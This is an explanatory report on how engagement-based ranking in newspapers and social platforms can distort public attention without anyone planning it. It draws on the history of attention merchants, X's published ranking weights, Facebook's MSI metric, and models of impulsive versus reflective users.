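# How engagement-driven media distort public attention without anyone planning it

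## What does it mean for media incentives to be misaligned?

Engagement-driven media are newspapers, broadcasters, websites and social platforms that choose what to publish or display largely by the audience response they expect. Most give their material away or sell it cheaply and earn their money from advertisers who want to reach their audience, so they have a reason to pursue whatever increases copies sold, viewers, clicks or time spent. Their incentives are misaligned when they can earn more by doing something other than serving their purpose. A newspaper's purpose is roughly to inform its readers, and a social platform's is to show its users things they will be glad to have seen. The complaint is at least as old as the yellow press of the 1890s. A harder question is whether these incentives can distort a whole public's attention when nobody in the business intends it.

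### How attention came to be for sale

In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained why attention is scarce. He used the example of his neighbours' two rabbits, a male and a female, which would soon multiply and make lettuce scarce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so the more information there is, the less attention each piece can get. Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He urged friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage.

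Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, calls anyone who attracts human attention in order to resell it an "attention merchant". In Columbia Law School's *Paying (for) Attention*, a 2016 interview, he includes television channels, celebrities and social media sites. Wu traces the business to New York in the 1830s. Most newspapers there cost six cents, and the leading one had a circulation of 2,600 in a city of 300,000, according to The Tyee (2016). Benjamin Day, a 23-year-old printer, reckoned he could sell a paper below cost and still make a profit if it drew a large general audience that bought soap and patent medicines. He launched the New York Sun in 1833 at one penny, with plenty of crime and human interest. In a public talk recorded in the Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* (2016), Wu argues that Day was the first publisher to see readers as the product and advertisers as the customers.

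Advertisers pay to reach an audience, so they want to know its size. In 1914 advertisers, agencies and publishers in the United States and Canada founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check publishers' figures. By the 1930s radio stations could learn from audience measurement which sequence of programmes kept people listening, and television later adopted the practice. Wu describes how ratings affected the American networks in the 1950s. Some 70 million people watched *I Love Lucy* on Monday nights, any network that competed with it lost money, and the networks dropped serious programmes such as Edward R. Murrow's *See It Now* because too few people watched them.

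Online platforms can measure attention in much more detail than newspapers could. Day knew how many copies of the Sun had sold but could only guess which story had sold them. A platform has a record for every item and every user, and can use it in a formula that decides what the user sees next. The first recommender systems, programs that pick items for each user, relied in the mid-1990s on people rating what they read. Few people bothered, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, so designers turned to what users did anyway, first clicks and purchases, later comments and watch time. The business has hardly changed. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising, and 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day in September, as Xinhua reported in *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct,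 operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

### Engagement, retention and proxies

Platforms measure both engagement and retention, which are easy to confuse. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which companies measure by, for example, the number of daily active users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, makes this distinction. It also points out that "the platform maximises X" can mean four different things. X may be a goal for the whole company, a target that a team must hit over six to twelve months, a metric used to decide after a week or two whether a new feature goes live, or a term in the formula that orders the feed. A company can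 therefore truthfully deny that maximising clicks is a company-wide goal, even if the formula that orders its feed does little except maximise them.

In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham argues that executives care mainly about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it. Teams pursue engagement as a proxy for retention because it is easier to measure quickly. The proxy is decent in one respect, since experiments show that people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement come back more often than people who see posts in order of time. But engagement records an immediate reaction, so it works better for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot, than for claims of fact, which they mostly cannot. Cunningham compares this to a market that sells apples by their looks alone, where growers would end up supplying beautiful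 apples with no taste.

Proxies also get worse with use. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but it also applies to schools. When British league tables ranked schools by how many pupils got at least a grade C in the GCSE, the national exam at sixteen, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. Helping a pupil climb from an F to an E did nothing for the school's place in the table. The number of pupils getting at least a C could therefore rise without a matching rise in what pupils as a whole had learned, which made it a less useful guide for parents than it had been before schools competed over it.

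A click on a plainly written headline is fair evidence that someone wanted to read the article, but once writers compose headlines to get clicks, a click is mainly evidence that the headline worked. Partnership on AI describes clickbait as the gap between the clicks an item gets and its value to the person clicking.

### Harm that nobody aims at

Emergent harm is harm that results from many parties each pursuing their own goals, without any of them intending it. Cunningham sketches a small model of how this can happen, with two kinds of publisher. Honest publishers pick their most clickable headlines from among the true ones, while careless publishers pick from all possible headlines, true or false. The most-clicked headlines will then be false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to distrust anything that sounds too good, but the pattern lasts because intriguing headlines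 are sometimes true, so readers cannot sort them perfectly. The careless publishers want clicks and are indifferent to truth, the honest ones want clicks within limits, and the readers want something interesting. None of them intends the headlines that most attract readers to be the ones most often false.

Attention deformation is a lasting gap between how public attention is distributed and a stated benchmark, either of importance or of people's own considered wishes. The phrase has no settled use in the literature, but communication scholars use the related terms "media hypes", "news waves" and "media storms" for cases in which the whole press concentrates on one event. Peter Vasterman argued in 2005 that such storms can inflate an event beyond any objective measure of its importance, as news outlets start to draw on each other's coverage. *Understanding news story chains using information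 retrieval and network clustering techniques* (2018) discusses his work. In *Junk news bubbles*, Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues describe a related disorder in which platforms and users put so much effort into spotting what is about to become popular that the public has less time to discuss each matter. Attention deformation is broader because it also covers subjects that stay neglected for years without any storm.

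Suppose a news site's ranking program fills all ten top slots with stories about Donald Trump because each of them gets high engagement. Partnership on AI uses this case to show what goes wrong when a system scores items one at a time. Every story may deserve its place, but the page as a whole can still be bad. If readers would give Trump three of the ten slots, and the site keeps giving him all ten, the deformation is the gap between three and ten. The benchmark has to be set before the coverage is judged, because otherwise "too much coverage" only means that the critic would have preferred something else.

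Narrative capture, as used here, occurs when outlets keep to one storyline, whatever the evidence, because departing from it would lose them audience or standing. The term has no settled meaning. The blog Unintended Consequences uses it for an industry or group changing the common story for its own benefit. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) defines the established, related term "media capture" as the systematic subordination of news media to the interests of ruling elites. This report's sense of narrative capture differs from both because it does not require a captor. It is closer to "audience capture", a popular term for an online personality's drift towards whatever their followers reward.

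Suppose a dozen outlets have reported for weeks that a minister lied about a contract, and then a document turns up that supports the minister. An editor who leads with it will annoy subscribers who came for the scandal and will look gullible to colleagues at the other outlets. Each editor therefore has a reason to put the document on page nine, without consulting the others and even if they privately think it is genuine.

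### Three explanations of the same pattern

The claim that these distortions can arise without planning depends on two mechanisms, local rewards and selection. Each writer, editor, creator or engineer gains by raising some number tied to their own work. Items and producers that score well get more reach, money and imitators, while the rest fade. If the number is biased in a consistent direction, for example by favouring alarm over importance, the small errors add up to a recognisable pattern of distortion instead of cancelling out.

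A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how alarming articles can come to dominate a platform without anyone intending it. Suppose alarming articles start with a tenth of the platform's reach, readers are twice as likely to click on an alarming article as on a calm one, and the platform divides each week's reach in proportion to the previous week's clicks. The ratio of alarming to calm then doubles every week, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. After five weeks it is 32:9, and alarming articles have 78 per cent of the reach, though no writer has changed what they write. If *r* is the advantage in clicks, the starting ratio is multiplied by *r* to the power *n* after *n* weeks, so even a 10 per cent advantage doubles the ratio in a little over seven weeks. Real platforms limit this growth, for example with rules for variety and penalties for low-quality items, and readers get bored, so we shouldn't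 expect the ratio to keep growing like this in practice. The calculation shows only that a strong tilt towards alarming articles is poor evidence that anyone planned it.

The design explanation, that somebody wants the distortion and arranges it, is plainly true in some cases Dragomir documents. In Russia, officials of the presidential administration meet senior editors every week to settle the themes of the coming week's coverage. Wu, by contrast, thinks the race for short-term attention usually favours the more lurid material, but he says in the Columbia Law School interview that his book does not portray attention merchants as evil.

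The demand explanation is that audiences get what they want. According to Cunningham, some platform engineers believe that users reveal their preferences by what they engage with, and that second-guessing them is paternalistic. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2024) gives a more refined economic version. It models an outlet that offers its audience both information and a narrative, which is an account that includes some of the true causes of an outcome and may omit others. In the model, audiences value optimistic beliefs, so demand for the outlet rises as it makes them more optimistic, and a misleading story can outsell full and accurate news.

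This rival explanation is harder to separate from the incentive thesis than the design explanation is, because both depend on the audience's choices. They differ on what a click means. Political scientist Kathleen Searles argues in *Pay more attention to attention* (2019) that the news industry distorts consumer demand when it mistakes clicks for attention. If she is right, the same people would reward different coverage under a different measure.

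One useful test is to change the measure that is rewarded while keeping the owners and audience the same. If incentives cause the slant, the content should change to suit the new measure. If the content reflects demand, people should go looking for what they have lost, or leave. If somebody designed the slant, that person should find another way to restore it.

Financial records and documents are especially useful for testing whether someone planned the distortion. A planner leaves instructions, or at least a beneficiary, and will often pay for the result. Dragomir notes that politically minded owners accept financial losses because favours and contracts more than make up for them. Cunningham estimates that large platforms often spend around 5 per cent of their total costs on moderating content, and that they limit abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics even where this loses them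 users. That counts against the idea that they set out to spread such material, although fear of advertisers and regulators explains part of the spending. A lack of written orders does not rule out a plan. Where a government gives its advertising only to friendly papers, editors learn from their peers' experience that criticism loses them advertising, and nobody has to instruct them. Each editor is responding to their own incentive, but somebody chose that incentive for its effect, so an investigator has to ask who set it and why.

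One way to test the demand explanation is to ask people what they want and then watch whether they stay. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the line of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Cunningham and colleagues quote this remark and also report a YouTube experiment that lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. This is hard to reconcile with the view that viewers had simply been getting what they wanted. But platforms often lose users when they demote abuse or hyper-partisan politics, and Cunningham reports that surveyed users have been fairly positive about content the platforms would rather not show. Demand may well explain more of the partisan shouting than of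 the clickbait. Retention is only a proxy for what people want, though, since they also return to things they wish they could leave alone.

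## How does a feed turn clicks into a ranking?

Each time someone opens a social media app, the platform chooses a few dozen posts out of millions and puts them in order. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders the feed mainly by the predicted probability that the user will engage with each post. A ranking formula scores each post by taking a weighted sum of its predicted engagements and making adjustments. Platforms usually keep the details secret. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, whose public code shows how the parts fit together.

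### From candidate posts to a score

X builds its main feed, "For You", in stages, according to the notes to its code (X, 2026). The system first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second group, a model represents the user's past engagement and each post as strings of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code X published in 2025 gathered about 1,700 candidates per visit. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts more than 48 hours old.

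Next, a neural network predicts what the user will do with each remaining post. X's notes list fifteen possible actions, including liking, replying, watching a video, muting the author and reporting the post. The predictions are specific to each user, so the same post can have a 10 per cent chance of a like from one user and almost none from another. Past clicks enter the ranking through these predictions. Cunningham points out that the most useful evidence is often simply how frequently this user has engaged with similar posts and how frequently other people have engaged with this one.

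The formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In symbols, *S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that action.

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was using to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Choosing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and a report −234.

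X's weights multiply the probabilities of likes and reports, not their counts, and on average a user is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. X's engineers added an explanation the day after some readers concluded that one report would cancel out 468 likes. If a post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.01 per cent chance of a report, the possible like adds 0.05 to its score and the possible report takes away 0.023. Reports are so rare that they would have little effect on the ranking without a very large weight.

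X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each additional post by the same author in a feed, to no less than a quarter of its original value. X needs these rules because its model predicts engagement for each post without considering the other candidates.

The platform can check its predicted probabilities against what users go on to do. The weights, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, are the platform's judgements about how much each action is worth, so better forecasting can't settle whether a reply should count ten or thirty times as much as a like.

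### How a short-term measure wins inside a company

At each of the four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, staff watch different numbers, and the numbers get more immediate from one level to the next:

| Level | Time span | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Continuing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | Six to twelve months | Change in daily users, views and quality, compared with users who did not get the new features |
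| Launch test | One to two weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
| Ranking formula | Every visit | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Retention changes too slowly to help much in a launch test. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook gave some users a nearly chronological feed. Ten days later, their time on the site was down by only 3 per cent and still falling, while their engagement, on the company's measure, had dropped by about 20 per cent. The results at that point were a strong signal about engagement but a faint one about whether people would stay.

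This does little damage when the two measures move together, as Cunningham says they do in many experiments, but the short test can give the wrong answer when they don't. Facebook also kept a group of users whose formula had fewer terms for quality. The biggest difference came from removing the terms that penalised clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured removing the penalties.

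The weights are hardest to connect to the long-term goal. To find the set that maximises retention, a platform would need many large, long experiments, but it can test only a few of the possible combinations. Existing records are easier to use but misleading, because people who comment a lot might have come back anyway. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus among platforms on how to solve this. Staff have to choose weights using incomplete evidence, sometimes in a hurry.

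### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than they had before. The company responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to different kinds of response. CNN's Rachel Metz described the change in 2021 in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, using internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Staff put together the first version of MSI in just over a month. In an internal note, staff asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" in that time to decide how many points each kind of response should get.

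Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also looked at experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment of about five words could count as significant. The company could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

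This scale did not record whether a comment was friendly. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 as a way to favour posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing interactions between people. According to an internal note from November 2019, interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed all rose during 2018. There were exceptions, such as India, where the change reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September Facebook was mixing in more video in eleven countries.

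The warnings began within the year, with a November 2018 memo on whether Facebook rewarded outrage. Its author had found that links to BuzzFeed, the online publisher, got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The author predicted that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits" and harm their audience, and compared the results to feeding users fast food, which works only for so long.

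According to an internal note of April 2019, several European political parties also complained to Facebook that the change had made politics worse, because engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had collapsed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". Parties have an obvious reason to blame someone else for their own attacks. But they were describing an incentive they disliked and had followed anyway, and the BuzzFeed analysis, which used different evidence, suggested the same effect.

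By early 2019, about a year after MSI's launch, Facebook's ranking team had also concluded that optimising for this proxy was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning the visits to the app that the company wanted.

Facebook was still slow to change the weights. In December 2019 an employee noted that all reaction emojis still counted equally, although people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on a serious post. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points. In July 2020 staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", and settled on 0, to take effect around 1 October. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the company had always counted likes, comments and shares. She also said it had tested the change before launch and kept updating the formula.

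Cunningham attributes the general slowness partly to nervousness. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgement to pick "trending" topics, the company shut down many projects that relied on such judgement. In 2020 it told News Feed engineers to avoid words like "trust", "quality" and "authority". Avoiding these words makes it hard for engineers to explain why an angry reaction should count for less than a loving one.

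A worked example shows how much the cut could achieve. Suppose a feed uses Facebook's points as its weights and ignores the closeness multiplier. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.26. Post B is an irritating news story, with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 4 per cent chance of an angry reaction and a 0.4 per cent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.004 × 30 = 0.37. B ranks above A, though the user is less than half as likely to respond to it. Post C is the same as B but starts more arguments, which raises the chance of a significant comment to 1 per cent and the score to 0.55.

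| Weight of an angry reaction | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Reducing the weight of anger moves the photo above B, but C stays on top even when that weight is zero, because people quarrel under it and each substantial comment earns 30 points. In 2021 Facebook also removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also modified their ranking for political and health content.

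### Why firms rank this way

Platforms rank by engagement mainly because people use ranked feeds more. The usual comparison is with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. From 2016 Twitter kept a small group of users on such a feed for years, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. In three-month experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram tried nearly chronological feeds. Users' attitudes barely changed, but time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. According to Cunningham's summary of the evidence, ranking by engagement typically raises the number of daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by at least 10 per cent.

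These figures measure the value of the whole ranking system, which includes quality scores and often hundreds of other terms. The "chronological" groups usually kept some filters and rules for variety, so nobody has cleanly isolated the effect of predicted engagement. Posts seen and minutes spent also don't measure retention, and the 2020 results did not include daily user counts.

An experiment on a small group also can't fully show what would happen if the whole platform switched to a chronological feed. Users in the experiment still read posts by authors who write for the ranked feed. If everyone switched, those authors might write differently, and friends who got fewer comments might post less. Cunningham expects these effects between users to make the true advantage of ranking larger than such experiments measure. That seems likely for the effect of fewer comments, but it's harder to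 guess what authors would do.

YouTube's experience suggests that firms can do better than simply counting clicks. Until 2012 its recommendations were designed to get clicks. The company later admitted that this had favoured videos that attracted clicks, for example with cleavage in their thumbnails, over ones that kept people watching. In 2012 it switched to a measure that included watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

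In an invented example, 10 per cent of the people shown a video with a misleading thumbnail click on it, and they watch for 30 seconds on average. An honest thumbnail gets clicks from 4 per cent, who watch for five minutes on average. A feed that ranks by clicks would put the misleading video first, but one that ranks by expected watch time would put the honest video first, because it averages 12 seconds of viewing for each person shown the thumbnail, compared with 3 for the misleading one.

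Watch time is still a measure of engagement, though. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper generally thought that longer and more effortful actions, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one, better predicted retention. That rule is sensible for keeping users, but Facebook's 30-point comment also took effort, and people will put a lot of effort into an argument.

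### Are the most engaging posts worse?

Many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, and that the link was strong enough to cause real problems in ranking. Quality here means a score that doesn't depend on the viewer, based for instance on whether a headline misleads or a page is spam. A 2019 analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020 Facebook compared posts by reach and by whether surveyed users thought them good or bad for the world. Among the posts with the highest reach, "bad" was more common than average and "good" less common. In 2021 and 2022 Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, a group that studies platform design, found that 60 to 80 per cent of them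 failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the material from elsewhere.

The link between engagement and quality is hard to measure because a platform's own filter can create one among the posts people see. If a pool has equal numbers of four kinds of post (engaging and good, engaging and poor, dull and good, dull and poor), engagement and quality are unrelated in it. But if a platform ranks by both and hides only the dull and poor posts, every poor post people see is engaging, while only half of the good ones are. An analyst who studied only the visible posts would find that engagement goes with low quality, even though the filter produced the whole pattern. Cunningham says it is unclear whether the 2019 analysis covered all the available posts or only those that users saw. The lists of most-viewed posts have the same weakness.

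Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, users with the chronological feed saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts. But the ranked feeds also penalised bad material, and those penalties alone could account for the differences, so the results don't show that ranking by engagement favours good material.

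Experiments that change only the quality terms are better evidence. When Facebook weakened its penalties on clickbait, activity rose for the first month. Watch time dipped for the first few weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Both results fit a real negative link between quality and short-term engagement, at least for the kinds of content those penalties covered. The effects were small, around half a per cent. The workshop's participants thought the link was stronger for political and health content, where public attention matters most.

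### Do platforms maximise engagement?

People who have worked on ranking often object, with good reason, that this description is unfair because no sensible platform maximises engagement alone. Publicly traded platforms tend to report the number of active users each quarter, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Most also give substantial weight to quality, even though this loses them some clicks.

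Cunningham gives a formula for how much weight quality should get if a firm cares only about retention. Put each post's predicted engagement *e* and quality *q* on a standard scale. Let *a* be the correlation between engagement and retention, *b* the correlation between quality and retention, and *g* the correlation between engagement and quality. Under the simplifying assumption that all three follow a joint normal distribution, the best prediction of how much a post helps retention is

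[(*a* − *gb*)*e* + (*b* − *ga*)*q*] / (1 − *g*²)

With the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *g* = −0.3, the weight on engagement is about 0.40 and the weight on quality is about 0.32. Quality gets about four fifths as much weight as engagement, although its own link with retention is only two thirds as strong. This is because choosing engaging posts tends to bring in poor ones, which drive people away later, and the quality term offsets that effect. On these assumptions, a purely selfish firm would still care a good deal about quality.

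The objection is right about what firms want, but they may not achieve it, because the formula depends on correlations with long-term retention, which firms find hard to measure. Firms also have a reason to value engagement beyond its link to the engaged user's own retention. A comment notifies and may please the person who receives it, which may bring that person back. Cunningham says that for this reason platforms will usually give up a little measured retention to get more engagement. Even a firm that fully maximised retention would have no particular reason to show people the most important news.

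### What has changed in the code since 2023

When Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. One reply was therefore worth 27 likes, close to Facebook's 30 in 2018, and a reply that the author then engaged with was worth 150 likes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, platforms tend to adjust such weights often. Twitter had already updated the file listing its weights once by the time that analysis appeared.

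The 2025 release was less informative. It contained 30 weights, all set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. They also found that some explicit rules were gone. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input and could use it to raise or lower the score by an amount that can't be determined from the code.

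X has since moved further in that direction. In January 2026 it released a system built around a version of Grok, its own large language model, and in its notes from May it says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Other platforms are heading the same way. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A learned model may well predict better, but an engineer can no longer find the line of code that favours a particular kind of post.

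The August 2026 release made the weights public again. By then X was predicting about sixty things for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code. The basic sum had stayed the same, but X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, so a reply now counted as much as ten likes.

To test the effect of this cut, Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, fitted it to posts about the 2024 American election, and compared how much exposure it gave to posts linking to low- and high-credibility websites. The new weights hardly changed the order of posts (the rank correlation with the old order was 0.995) or the gap in exposure between the two groups. Li and Gao then tried 2,083 other sets of weights, and about three quarters of them widened the gap.

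Li and Gao's explanation is that in a sum, one kind of engagement can always replace another. A post that few people want to discuss can still score well if enough people repost it, which takes one click. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46 per cent on high-credibility ones. The study is a simulation, and a website's reputation is a rough guide to whether a given post is true. Li and Gao also treat replies as a sign of thoughtful engagement, but Facebook's experience suggests that this depends heavily on what people are replying to.

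Some distortions come from mistakes. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow. MediaPost's *X* (2026) named this as a possible factor in the app's volatility. Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026) reported that, in the same week, X began prioritizing posts from people who follow each other.

X has continued to adjust the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's AI-assisted reading of the December 2026 code, reports that the weight of "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and that of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. A reply between people who follow each other now has a weight of 20, about 28 times that of a like, which is roughly the ratio for ordinary replies on Twitter in 2023. X has also started to label posts that fish for replies, in an attempt to repair a proxy that authors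 have learned to exploit. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts don't count towards their ranking, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched on this exclusion, which is missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot check that the published code is the code X runs.

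## Can a platform that wants satisfied users still serve them badly?

A platform can want satisfied users and still serve them badly, because it sees what people do and has to guess what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) isolates this problem by modelling a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, not profit. The platform has plenty of data on behaviour but almost none on welfare, so it assumes that people who stay longer are happier. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference.

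Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest eats nearly all of them without thinking. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it. A host who looks only at how fast the bowl empties will treat chips and salad alike.

### Two selves in one user

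The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, each item gives it a value of *v* on average, and after that, further items give it nothing. The outside option *W* is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else. A wanted item therefore brings an average net gain of *v* − *W*, and an unwanted one brings a net loss of *W*.

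The reflective self also knows that it may get stuck, so it opens the app only if it expects the visit as a whole to be worthwhile.

A visit starts with the wanted items. There is always at least one, and the run ends after each item with probability 1 − *q*, so its average length is 1/(1 − *q*). The unwanted items come next. If the last wanted item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the user leaves at once and there are none, so their average number is *p*/(1 − *p*). (One sentence in the paper gives *q* as the chance that the reflective self is done, but the formulas correctly use 1 − *q*.) Together these give

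average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The visit in the last row never happens because the reflective self expects a loss. The user breaks even at *p* = 10/11, or about 0.91, where an average visit lasts 20 items.

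Other models divide the decisions differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. Under that model, clicks are better evidence of what people want than watch time is. But YouTube's trouble with misleading thumbnails before 2012 suggests that many clicks are impulsive too.

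### Why engagement can rise until people leave

Suppose the platform makes its feed more compelling and *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Sessions grow from 11 items to 19, which looks like success, but the user loses eight ninths of the benefit. If *p* rises past 0.91, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when *p* is the only thing the platform can change, the value that maximises session length is the one that leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

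In the model, a user who gains 1 from each visit comes back just as reliably as a user who gains 9, so a platform that watches retention would notice the problem only when it is too late.

In a real population, users would leave more gradually, because their alternatives differ. Suppose 100 users have *W* = 1 and 100 have *W* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.9 everyone visits, and together they view 3,800 items. At *p* = 0.95 the users with better alternatives leave, but the others stay because they still gain 15 − 9.5 = 5.5 from a visit. The average session rises from 19 items to 29, while the total falls to 2,900. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms track how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

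In the model, users stay away whenever they expect a loss, so no user's visits leave them worse off on average. The model therefore can't explain people who open an app every day and would be better off without it. Explaining them would require adding habit, poor forecasts of how a visit will go, or something that bypasses the reflective self, such as a video that a friend embeds in a message. The model also leaves out creators, who adjust what they make to what the feed rewards.

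### When engagement is a good guide

If *p* is zero and the platform finds items that people value more and want more of, sessions and welfare rise together. Most real improvements are mixed, since a livelier video may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. If *v* = 2 + *p*, with *W* and *q* as before, raising *p* increases net value at first, to a peak of about 14.7 when *p* is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. Sessions keep getting longer after that, and when *p* reaches 0.95, people view between 29 and 30 items and gain nothing. So more compelling content can be good for users up to a point, but the platform can't tell from session length when it has passed that point.

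Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it is harder to stop consuming, or it keeps people wanting more for longer while giving them less per item, or both. The second case requires no inner conflict. Someone with a dripping tap may sit through a long series of padded repair videos because the answer is always in the next one. With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.2, they watch 20 videos for a net value of 4. Better videos, with *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 2, would have given them a net value of 10 from 10 videos.

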